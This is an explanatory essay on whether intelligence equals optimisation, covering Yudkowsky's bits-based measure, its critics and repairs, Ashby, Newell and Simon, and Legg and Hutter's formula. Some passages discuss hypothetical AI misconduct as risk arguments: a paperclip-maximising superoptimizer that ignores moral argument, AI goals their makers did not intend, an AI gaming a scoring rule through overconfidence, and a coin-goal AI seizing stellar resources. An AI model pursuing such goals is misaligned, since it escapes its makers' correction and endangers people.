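# Is Artificial Intelligence Best Understood as Optimisation?

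## The claim that intelligence is optimisation

Optimisation means moving a state or a choice higher in some ranking from worse to better. One influential view in artificial intelligence (AI) research equates intelligence with skill at optimisation, so that a system is intelligent to the degree that it pushes outcomes towards those that rank high by some standard. The idea goes back to the 1950s and underlies much of the worry about AI systems more capable than people. Its critics identify intelligence with other abilities, such as learning efficiently or judging which goals are worth pursuing.

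People disagree partly because they use the slogan "intelligence is optimisation" for quite different claims. A route planner, a program that gives driving directions, is simple enough to show how these claims differ.

### A route planner

A driver wants to get from home to the railway station, and three roads lead there. The ring road takes 18 minutes, the road through town 22 and the coast road 31. These roads are the options, and the objective is a short journey time. A route planner compares the three times (the search) and returns the ring road (the result).

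Suppose roadworks sometimes close the ring road, and the diversion stretches the trip to 40 minutes. The outcome space, the set of possible results, then has four members: arrival after 18, 22, 31 or 40 minutes. A preference ordering ranks these from worse to better without showing how much better one is than another. A ranking is enough to choose a road when each road leads to one certain outcome, but not when the outcome depends on chance. If the ring road closes one day in five, without warning, its average time is 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 40 = 22.4 minutes, and the town road is slightly faster on average. If it closes one day in ten, its average falls to 20.2 minutes and the ring road is faster. Choosing between them requires a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to show how much better one is than another. For a driver who minds every extra minute equally, the negative of the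 journey time works. Counting in seconds, or adding ten minutes to every trip for parking, changes the numbers but none of the choices. More generally, adding a constant to any utility function or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the choices unchanged.

Real road maps have far too many routes to compare one by one. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The classic method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the start. It repeatedly picks the junction with the lowest travel time found so far among those not yet picked, follows every road out of it, and updates the travel times of the junctions at the other ends if this route is quicker. When it picks the destination, the travel time it has found is the lowest possible. On average, it processes 9.3 million junctions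 per request and takes about 2.2 seconds.

Like Dijkstra's algorithm, hub labelling finds the exact optimum, but it does most of its computation in advance. For every junction it stores a list of "hubs" with the travel times to them, chosen so that any two junctions share at least one hub on the quickest route between them. To answer a request, the program adds the two stored times for each shared hub and returns the smallest sum. Preparation takes 37 minutes and the lists fill 18.8 gibibytes of memory, but each answer then takes 0.56 microseconds, roughly four million times faster than with Dijkstra's algorithm.

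### Four claims under one slogan

The plainest reading of "intelligence is optimisation" is as a definition of intelligence. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) equated intelligence with "efficient optimization", meaning the power to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, measured in bits and divided by the resources used. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases a mathematical definition on experts' informal ones. Experiments cannot refute a definition, but it can still classify cases badly. A route planner, for example, finds the provably best of an astronomical number of routes, yet few people would call it intelligent. A defender can answer that the planner optimises in only one narrow field and that intelligence requires breadth. This is a fair answer, but it implies that optimising superbly is not sufficient for intelligence.

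The slogan can also be read as advice to predict what a system will do from what it is good at bringing about, ignoring how it works inside. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose victory is much easier to predict than its moves. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), said something similar in 2016, that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. The advice works for the route planner, because anyone with the map and the objective can work out the travel time it will return without knowing which algorithm is running. One can predict a thermostat in the same way while denying that it has any intelligence, so the advice does not depend on defining intelligence as optimisation.

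*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes an attempt to infer what drivers want from the routes they take. Assuming that drivers minimise travel time predicted the exact route on 39% of trips. Adding hand-designed penalties raised this to 43%, and an objective learned from the trips reached 50%. The drivers had navigation running, so some were presumably following the app's suggestions. The paper also notes that many different objectives fit the same set of trips. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that ascribing a goal shorten the description of what the system does, which a goal that fits any behaviour would not do.

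Another claim, about mechanism, is that an intelligent system contains something that represents options and searches through them. Dijkstra's algorithm searches when a request arrives, whereas the hub-label program only compares a few stored sums. A complete table of answers would remove even that comparison, but it would need a petabyte of memory. An observer's prediction succeeds equally for both planners, but the claim about mechanism holds for Dijkstra's algorithm and almost fails for the hub-label program, because the searching behind its stored lists took place during preparation.

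Finally, the slogan can be advice to builders to choose an objective and optimise it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) can be read this way, since it proposes that maximising reward is enough to drive the abilities that make up intelligence. Route planning shows a limit of this advice. Bast and colleagues observed that by 2015 every leading method for road networks already found provably exact solutions, so more powerful optimisation of travel time would not have improved the routes. Yet Google's planner improved a good deal when its engineers replaced the objective, because drivers care about distance, hills, safety and scenery as well as time. The engineers found the better objective by optimisation too, adjusting the rewards on road segments until the drivers' own routes scored well against the planner's. The advice therefore still holds, but without the assumption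 that builders can write down what they want at the start.

### Optimisation without a mind

An optimisation process is anything that reliably moves things up an ordering, whether or not it has a mind. The two most important examples in this debate are natural selection and gradient descent.

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting these parameters. A formula scores the network's errors, and for each parameter the procedure calculates how the score would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces error, and repeats the process many times. The procedure uses no forecast of later steps and no description of the finished network.

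Natural selection has a similar arithmetic. Take a population of beetles, half with legs 10 millimetres long and half with legs of 12, whose offspring inherit leg length exactly. The long-legged beetles leave 1.1 offspring for every 0.9 that the short-legged ones leave. Average leg length in the next generation rises from 11 to 11.1 millimetres. The Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary biology, gives the same figure as a product: the slope of reproductive success against leg length (0.1 per millimetre) times the variance in leg length (1 square millimetre). Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a scaling factor, the step size. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts both into one formula:

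Δθ = **M**f + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters or traits, f is the slope of performance, and **M** rescales the step (in the beetles it is the variance). The term b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In an older equation by the geneticist Russell Lande, average traits climb the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness, which *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes as literal gradient ascent. The paper also reports a proof that a class of algorithms built on one model from population genetics becomes equivalent, in the limit, to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates slopes from samples of the data.

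The shared mathematics does not by itself show that a process is optimising. Frank is explicit that the formula is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it holds equally for a population that is not improving. In Yudkowsky's example, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first, and a population repeating this cycle is not optimising anything. Natural selection deserves to be called optimisation because of the many cases in which chance mutations, retained for reasons other than chance, built up into eyes and wings.

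It does not follow that natural selection is intelligent, because the definition requires optimisation to be efficient. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards, since engineers get results with vastly less time and material. It is also unsettled what counts as optimisation. The research group Dovetail, in its wiki page *Optimization*, reports that researchers do not agree on this either formally or intuitively, and some physical definitions would include a ball rolling into a valley.

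### Where the idea came from

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave an early version of the claim in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of picking the right element out of a set, and suggested that intellectual power may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". His paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, from the same year, adds that producing ideas is easy. A child doodling symbols at random will eventually write a correct equation, along with many false ones. Training leads the child to write fewer false equations, and Ashby counts this reduction as the gain in intelligence.

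Ashby measured selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a 1-bit selection. The secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection. Both select the same plumber, but the amount of selection depends on the options each one starts with. Since a small selection can lead to a much larger one, Ashby concluded that a machine can perform more selection than its designer.

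Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, applied the idea to a machine's internal workings. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they described a problem as a test for solutions plus a generator of candidates. They proposed that systems which manipulate symbols solve problems by heuristic search, producing candidates and using clues in the problem to modify them until one passes the test. If solutions were scattered entirely at random, one system could outperform another only by luck. Newell and Simon therefore held that intelligence lies in finding and using the order in a problem, and denied that the amount of search measures it.

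Newell and Simon took their evidence from chess, where programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches. Grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred, because a master recognises something like 50,000 patterns and the moves that go with them. A change of viewpoint can remove search altogether. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trying every arrangement would take practically for ever. But the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Newell and Simon are therefore awkward predecessors to cite for the view that intelligence is searching hard.

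The most quoted formula comes from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In the next answer, which is quoted less often, McCarthy says that no solid definition independent of human intelligence exists yet, because nobody can say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He also complained that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, which would be an odd complaint if achieving the goal were all that mattered.

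### What hangs on the answer

The answer affects where people who build AI should put their effort. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis supports work on rewards and training, while Newell and Simon's lecture supports work on stored knowledge and better ways of representing a problem. The experience with Google Maps suggests working on the objective first.

The stakes are higher for systems more capable than people. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, proposed replacing the word "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". They argued that people associate intelligence with honesty and other good traits, and so expect a very intelligent machine to be good. "Superoptimizer" implies only that the machine is very good at achieving its goals. If its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, its ability gives it no reason to stop at a reasonable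 number or to listen to moral argument.

The warning about the word is sound, but the forecast needs more support. It assumes that a highly capable machine has a goal which it carries from one situation to the next, and neither a definition nor a record of successful predictions establishes that. Yudkowsky would reply that the inner workings do not matter, because if a machine's actions kill everyone, it does not help that the machine was "not really intelligent". He is right about the harm, but the inner workings still affect what a machine will do next, as the two route planners show. If a bridge closes, Dijkstra's algorithm, running on the corrected map, finds a way round at the next request. The hub-label program keeps returning times calculated with the bridge open until somebody repairs or rebuilds its lists. The two planners' past answers would not have revealed this difference.

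## Intelligence as steering towards improbable outcomes

Yudkowsky's way of measuring optimisation builds on the Deep Blue example, in which an observer can foresee the machine's victory but not its moves. The outcomes of most physical events cannot be predicted without working through the steps that lead to them. To work out where the balls on a billiards table will stop after a shot, one normally has to follow every collision. *Optimization* adds that the more intelligent the opponent, the more confidently an observer can expect a final position that ranks high in that opponent's preferences. Yudkowsky's formal measure quantifies how improbable that position would be if nothing had been steering towards it.

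### The measure

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a preference ordering and some way of measuring the size of the outcome space, which for a finite space can be simple counting. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred and divides by the number of all outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target that the system hit. Real targets can be extraordinarily small: shuffling the letters of a book at random would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore takes a logarithm and gives the answer in bits, the unit Ashby used for selection. Where some outcomes are likelier than others, probabilities replace the count:

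OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x under the default distribution)

Here OP is optimisation power and x is the outcome that occurred. The default distribution gives each outcome's probability if the supposed optimiser were absent or acted at random.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by mattmacdermott (a forum username) and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. A system that achieves the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good and the default probability of doing as well is therefore 2/8, or 1/4. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. A result that chance would match only once in a million tries scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 20-bit result is about a thousand times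 rarer than a 10-bit one.

Yudkowsky's measure counts every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so it gives a high score only when few outcomes rank that high. A measure based on the exact result would give every sequence of 30 coin flips 30 bits, because each sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. A high score does not require the best possible outcome. Almost no arrangement of the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a Toyota Corolla is a vehicle of any kind, so the car's designers achieved a very improbable outcome, even though faster and safer cars are possible.

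Yudkowsky also interprets the number as a kind of order, by analogy with physics. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the right position gains one bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires an equal amount of disorder to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. This is still a gain for people, because they care about the switch and not the photon, but a being that cared equally about every physical detail could never make a net gain.

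The number can also be read as a measure of how surprised an observer should be by the result if they believe no optimiser is around. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser, but a commenter on the post found a gap in this step. If any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Inferring an optimiser also requires knowing how probable the result would be if an optimiser were present, which the formula leaves out.

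The score also measures a particular result, so it can rise without the system becoming more capable. Another commenter imagined a robot that earns 3 bits for solving an eight-position puzzle once and 6 bits for solving it twice. The commenter proposed separating the optimisation a system exerts on one occasion from its power, meaning the average it would exert if the occasion were repeated. Yudkowsky had noticed something similar about Deep Blue, whose programmers optimised once, when they wrote it, while the program has to optimise every game afresh.

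### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky ends the post by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as a raw number of bits. The conditions "efficient" and "cross-domain" exclude different cases.

The efficiency condition excludes natural selection, or at least ranks it very low, because its designs took 3.85 billion years and, on Yudkowsky's figure, about 10⁴⁴ experiments. The cross-domain condition excludes specialists. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could optimise only chess positions. Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated in 1997, could have knocked the computer off the table if the rules had allowed it. That would have taken much less optimisation than finding a winning move, yet Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted it. The cross-domain condition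 requires breadth only across worlds with some regularity, because most conceivable worlds are too disordered for any method to succeed.

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues for this definition mostly by comparison with flight. A good definition should separate what a thing does from the form it takes. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but this does not help anyone design an aeroplane, and Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The definition should also be quantitative, as aerodynamic lift is, and should not centre on humans, since a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon would have been little help to the Wright brothers. It should also give credit for creative shortcuts. Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is illegal in chess, but equivalent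 shortcuts are allowed in most of life.

The definition must also allow comparison between systems with different goals. The average utility a system achieves doesn't allow this, because anyone can shift or rescale a utility function freely, which leaves the two systems' averages with no common scale. Measuring in bits avoids the problem, because a one-in-a-million result is equally rare whatever the goal.

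Yudkowsky openly gives up the criterion that a definition of intelligence should provide a practical test, though he would like to have one. No fixed test can allow for every shortcut, and nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for a real-world problem, so outside toy cases the definition is quantitative only in principle. The measure serves instead as a "gold standard" that practical methods approximate. This weakens the comparison with lift, which engineers can measure on an actual wing.

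The definition also fits poorly with the last item on the list, that a machine able to build a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star) should count as very intelligent. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere to power endless checks that the coin is gone. It scores at most about 1 bit, because half of the default outcomes already satisfy its goal. The cross-domain condition could fix this, but applying it requires knowing what the machine would do with other goals, which we cannot tell from its actual result.

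### A trivial string and a pleasant song

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that an easy task can score higher than a hard one. He compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. A few lines of code can do this, but only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Composing a song takes real ability, but success scores less because far more strings qualify.

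Yudkowsky replied that the string looks easy only because people see the pattern at once. They also have to invent the short program that writes it, but they do this without noticing. Someone who could not see the pattern, and had only a tester that returned "pass" or "fail", would find the string harder than the song. In Yudkowsky's view, Ord had described impressiveness, which depends on how humans in particular simplify a search and is best built from the simpler notion of optimisation. Another participant answered that the result depends on the kind of tester. If it reported how close each attempt came, changing one bit at a time would soon solve the string problem, while the song would remain hard.

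The reply makes the measure consistent, but bits then describe the size of a target rather than the ability needed to hit it, which is what the definition was supposed to capture. Dividing by resources makes the problem in Ord's case worse, because a tiny program that scores almost 10 million bits in a fraction of a second is extremely efficient. Only the cross-domain condition stops it from counting as highly intelligent. Ord therefore asked which domains count and how to combine their scores, and thought that without an answer the proposal was no more precise than Legg and Hutter's definition. Yudkowsky did concede that it is more natural to speak of optimisation over many problems than over one, since for a single problem the message "this is the goal" may be no shorter than "this is the output".

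Four years later, a commenter raised the same difficulty under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. The commenter compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard problem, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. One can choose instances of both so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. A pocket calculator and a machine that could solve every satisfiability problem would then get the same score.

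Armstrong's own objection was that a rarer solution need not be much better. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and such an AI would be nothing to fear. Commenters answered that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already score 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, no amount of further optimisation can add much. They are right, but they thereby concede Armstrong's point that we cannot infer from the number of bits how much difference a machine will make.

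A more familiar but weaker objection is that exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best, seems to get the highest possible score despite being the crudest method. Armstrong pointed out that the measure applies to the results a system achieves. If a machine needs a thousand years to complete its search but will be destroyed in one, it achieves nothing and scores zero. This defence works as long as the score belongs to a particular machine, with its hardware and deadline, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

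### Dividing by resources

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the other half of the definition, arguing that it makes little sense to divide optimisation power by "resources used". He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on each of several inputs. Such a function can show how much output would rise with a little more memory, time or whatever one decides to call intelligence.

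Yudkowsky gives an example that shows how crude the division is. One mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both average 40 bits per trillion operations. But an 80-bit result is about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times rarer than a 40-bit one, so the second mind is probably much better designed. Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving" and a way of saying that resources matter. He fell back on a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves many pairs unranked, including any in which one mind does better but also uses more.

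Yudkowsky did not accept Hanson's alternative either. Economists can add up different inputs and outputs because markets put prices on them. Ideas are harder to add up, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices also depend on the judgement of hedge funds, whose own intelligence is part of what needs measuring, and relying on these prices makes it impossible to ask how intelligent a whole economy is. Valuing inputs is also difficult within a single mind. If a mind prefers two units of processing to one of memory, memory may be worth less to it, or it may be using memory badly. Yudkowsky left this as an open question for economists. Hanson's criticism therefore stands, but his alternative requires values for inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to supply these for a mind observed from outside.

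Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, since these too let people achieve unlikely goals. A commenter turned this into a counterexample, in which the village idiot is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then steer the world further than Einstein could. Counting the money as a resource partly answers the counterexample, but it requires already knowing which advantages are resources and which are intelligence, and knowing a password does not fit clearly into either category.

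*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* raises a newer form of Hanson's question. It argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, regardless of how good his brain is in isolation. If so, a record of improbable achievements is better evidence of a person's position than of their mind. This undermines the use of outcomes to rank minds, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that a machine that steers well is dangerous, since winning trust is one way of steering.

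### Choosing the baseline

Every score depends on the default distribution, which the formula does not supply. A critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but the first gets an enormous score because the best possible world is one state among an astronomical number, while the second gets a far lower one.

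The gap depends on taking all possible worlds as the baseline. If the default is instead a random press of one of the two buttons, the perfect world scores 1 bit and the taco 0. This baseline seems fairer to the person at the buttons, but the measure's definition gives no reason to choose it. The critic similarly pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so any sensible default must differ between the two places. Setting those defaults requires working out how hard the task is in each place, which is roughly what the measure was meant to reveal.

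The critic also objected to making a property of a system depend on an observer's beliefs, since someone who fully understood the system would never find its results surprising. A defender replied that the score records how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, which an observer can calculate even when they know one was. The defender added that the score measures the amount of optimisation without defining what optimisation is, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

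Even so, that assumption is hard to make. The essay *Meaning and Agency*, which a commenter quoted under *Optimisation Measures*, discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict any of the turns. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random, but Yudkowsky does not believe his friend drives this way, because he expects the friend to reach the airport by some route. To construct the baseline, he has to disregard the friend's competence while keeping everything else he knows, which requires already knowing where the optimiser is. The measure can therefore be used to check a suspected optimiser, but it is a poor way to find one.

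### Attempts to repair the measure

The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. In a counterexample from mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one third. A safe action that guarantees the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, and has an expected utility of 3. A gamble with even chances of the best outcome (1.58 bits) and the worst (0 bits) averages 0.79 bits, but its expected utility is only 2. The measure therefore scores the gamble higher, although an agent with these utilities should prefer the safe action.

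Yudkowsky suggested avoiding this problem by counting plans instead of outcomes. Given a utility function, the score depends on what fraction of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. The safe action then scores higher than the gamble. But the score now also depends on how we weight the possible plans and whose probabilities we use to judge them. If the mind being studied has better probabilities than the observer, the observer will underestimate it. A sign of this is that the mind keeps doing better on average than the observer expected.

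Making the score reflect the size of utility differences is harder, because the numbers in a utility function are partly arbitrary. The safe action raises expected utility from 7/3 to 3, a gain of 2/3. Multiplying every utility by ten raises the gain to 20/3, although nobody's preferences have changed. Dividing the gain by the starting value, along lines that the researcher Alex Altair tentatively proposed in 2012, removes the effect of scaling and gives the safe action a score of 0.29. But adding 10 to every utility, which also leaves preferences unchanged, lowers that score to 0.05.

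*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid both faults by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score then depends on what fraction of the default expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The post warns that adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. But in this example, adding one with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's original measure, because the utilities 0, 3 and 4 are almost identical when measured from −1,000. The repair fails whether the score rises or falls, because an impossible event has changed it, and here that event has also erased the differences the repair was meant to register.

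John Wentworth connected utility with bits in a different way. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, and an outcome with probability q takes −log₂ q bits to describe. Wentworth showed that one can turn a utility function into a set of probabilities so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. In the base-2 version, each outcome gets a weight of 2 raised to the power of its utility, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Each extra unit of utility therefore shortens the description by one bit. For example, utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, which sum to 25. The probabilities are then 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the descriptions take about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits.

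The equivalence is exact, and it offers a new picture of what maximisers do. A builder who wants a house is making the world resemble a model in which there is probably a house. But the equivalence does not provide a unit of optimisation, because its "bits" are renamed units of utility and their size is just as arbitrary. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 also doubles the differences in description length, to 6 bits and 2 bits.

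After these failures, *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) listed six formal conditions that a utility-based measure would have to satisfy and tested the existing proposals against them.

| Condition | Meaning | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | Fails | Passes |
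| Invariance under scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Zero for no change | An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero | Fails | Passes |
| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | Fails | Passes |
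| Convex-linearity | The score of a random mixture of actions is the average of their scores | Passes | Fails |

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should show something that utility functions do not already show, just as Shannon's measure of information showed something that probabilities alone did not, and it should not change greatly because of irrelevant details.

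The central result is that a measure meets the six formal conditions if and only if it is expected utility with the zero point set at the default and some choice of scale. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes, but we learn little from it. Although the post has "impossibility" in its title, it presents the result only as moderately strong evidence that the seventh condition must fail, because some subtle way of setting the scale might still prove interesting.

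Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts from "disturbance", the amount by which an action changes the default probabilities, regardless of anyone's goals. The optimisation in a result is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count. A matching term handles actions that make things worse. Garrabrant's post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.33. Under Yudkowsky's measure the averages are 0.90 and 0.99 bits, and leaving the odds at 50% still scores half a bit, which is hard to justify. But Garrabrant's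 formula is also odd, because making the good outcome certain scores infinitely many bits.

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the conditions themselves. Suppose someone wants to maximise income. Taking a menial job pays better than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, so strict monotonicity gives the job the higher score, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. The respondent granted that optimisation power might reasonably track difficulty instead of desirability. In the post, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had already raised two doubts about their project. Utility functions may already be the right measure, or optimisation may need only a preference ordering, as Altair has argued. If Altair is right, most of the failures in Yudkowsky's column are not faults, and his measure would be a coherent measure of how rare a success was, though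 not of how much it was worth.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the view in 2025, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, but they no longer ask for a precise definition. One page of the supplement, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, treats intelligence as a label for something that people can observe but do not yet understand well. As an example, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in thirty years humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and chimpanzees have won none, and they argue that the explanation must have something to do with brains. They apply the label to capabilities, not to the processes that produce them.

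They divide the capabilities into prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares an intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though they work very differently.

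Prediction has an objective standard, because there is only one reality to check it against, but the scoring rule has to reward honest probabilities. Suppose an AI thinks one possibility has an 80% chance, and its reward is the probability it assigned to whatever happens. If it reports 80% and 20%, it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement prints 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If it claims to be 100% certain, it earns 0.8 on average, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Scoring the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive, since an AI that claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Minds that start with the same information and improve at prediction should therefore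 come to agree.

Steering has no such standard, because equally skilled people can want opposite results, as opposing generals may in a war. Ending up with a pineapple pizza is a failure of steering for Alice, who likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, but a success for Bob, whose tastes are the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that much of the skill is useful for any goal, just as driving lessons help wherever the driver wants to go. They worry that while more training data and computing power tend to correct an AI's mistaken predictions, nothing comparable corrects a goal that its makers did not want.

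The 2008 formula already had the free parameter, since it takes a preference ordering as an input and works equally well for any. The supplement now gives a scoring rule for prediction but none for steering, so there is no longer a measure of steering for Ord and Hanson to object to. But this means the restatement fails Yudkowsky's own earlier demand for a quantitative definition, at least for steering, the half of intelligence that matters more to the book's warning.

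Yudkowsky and Soares say that "various formal results" support the division into prediction and steering. One complaint is that they leave these results vague, though they do name two. The first, the logarithmic scoring rule, gives a trainer a way to grade probabilities, but it does not show that every capable system has them. The second, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that anyone whose choices under risk are consistent enough acts as if maximising a utility function. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it supports the steering half but does not explain where the beliefs come from. Yudkowsky and Soares refer to other results of this kind without naming them. They also accept that real AI systems need not contain separate parts for prediction and steering, and that predicting well itself takes some steering. The division therefore describes what a capable system achieves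 without specifying how it is built.

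## Intelligence as earning reward in many environments

In 2007, Legg and Hutter had already proposed an answer to Ord's question about domains. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Their formal definition scores an agent by the reward it can expect to earn across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight given to simpler environments.

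### The formula

The score is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent with policy π, the rule for choosing the agent's next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(μ,π) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is that environment's weight.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a guessing game. In each round the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent detects the bias and changes its guess. The environment's rule for giving rewards defines the goal, so the agent needs no instructions. People train dogs with treats in the same way.

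Defining V requires deciding how to weigh earlier rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a reward of 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. The first agent is far ahead after 100 rounds but behind after 1,000. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, but with a factor of 0.95 an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks require planning further. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

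K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning that it can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so they must be weighted somehow, and Legg and Hutter chose a weighting that favours agents who use Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. People use Occam's razor when they continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and gives 58. The weight depends on how complex an environment is, not how difficult, and an intricate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

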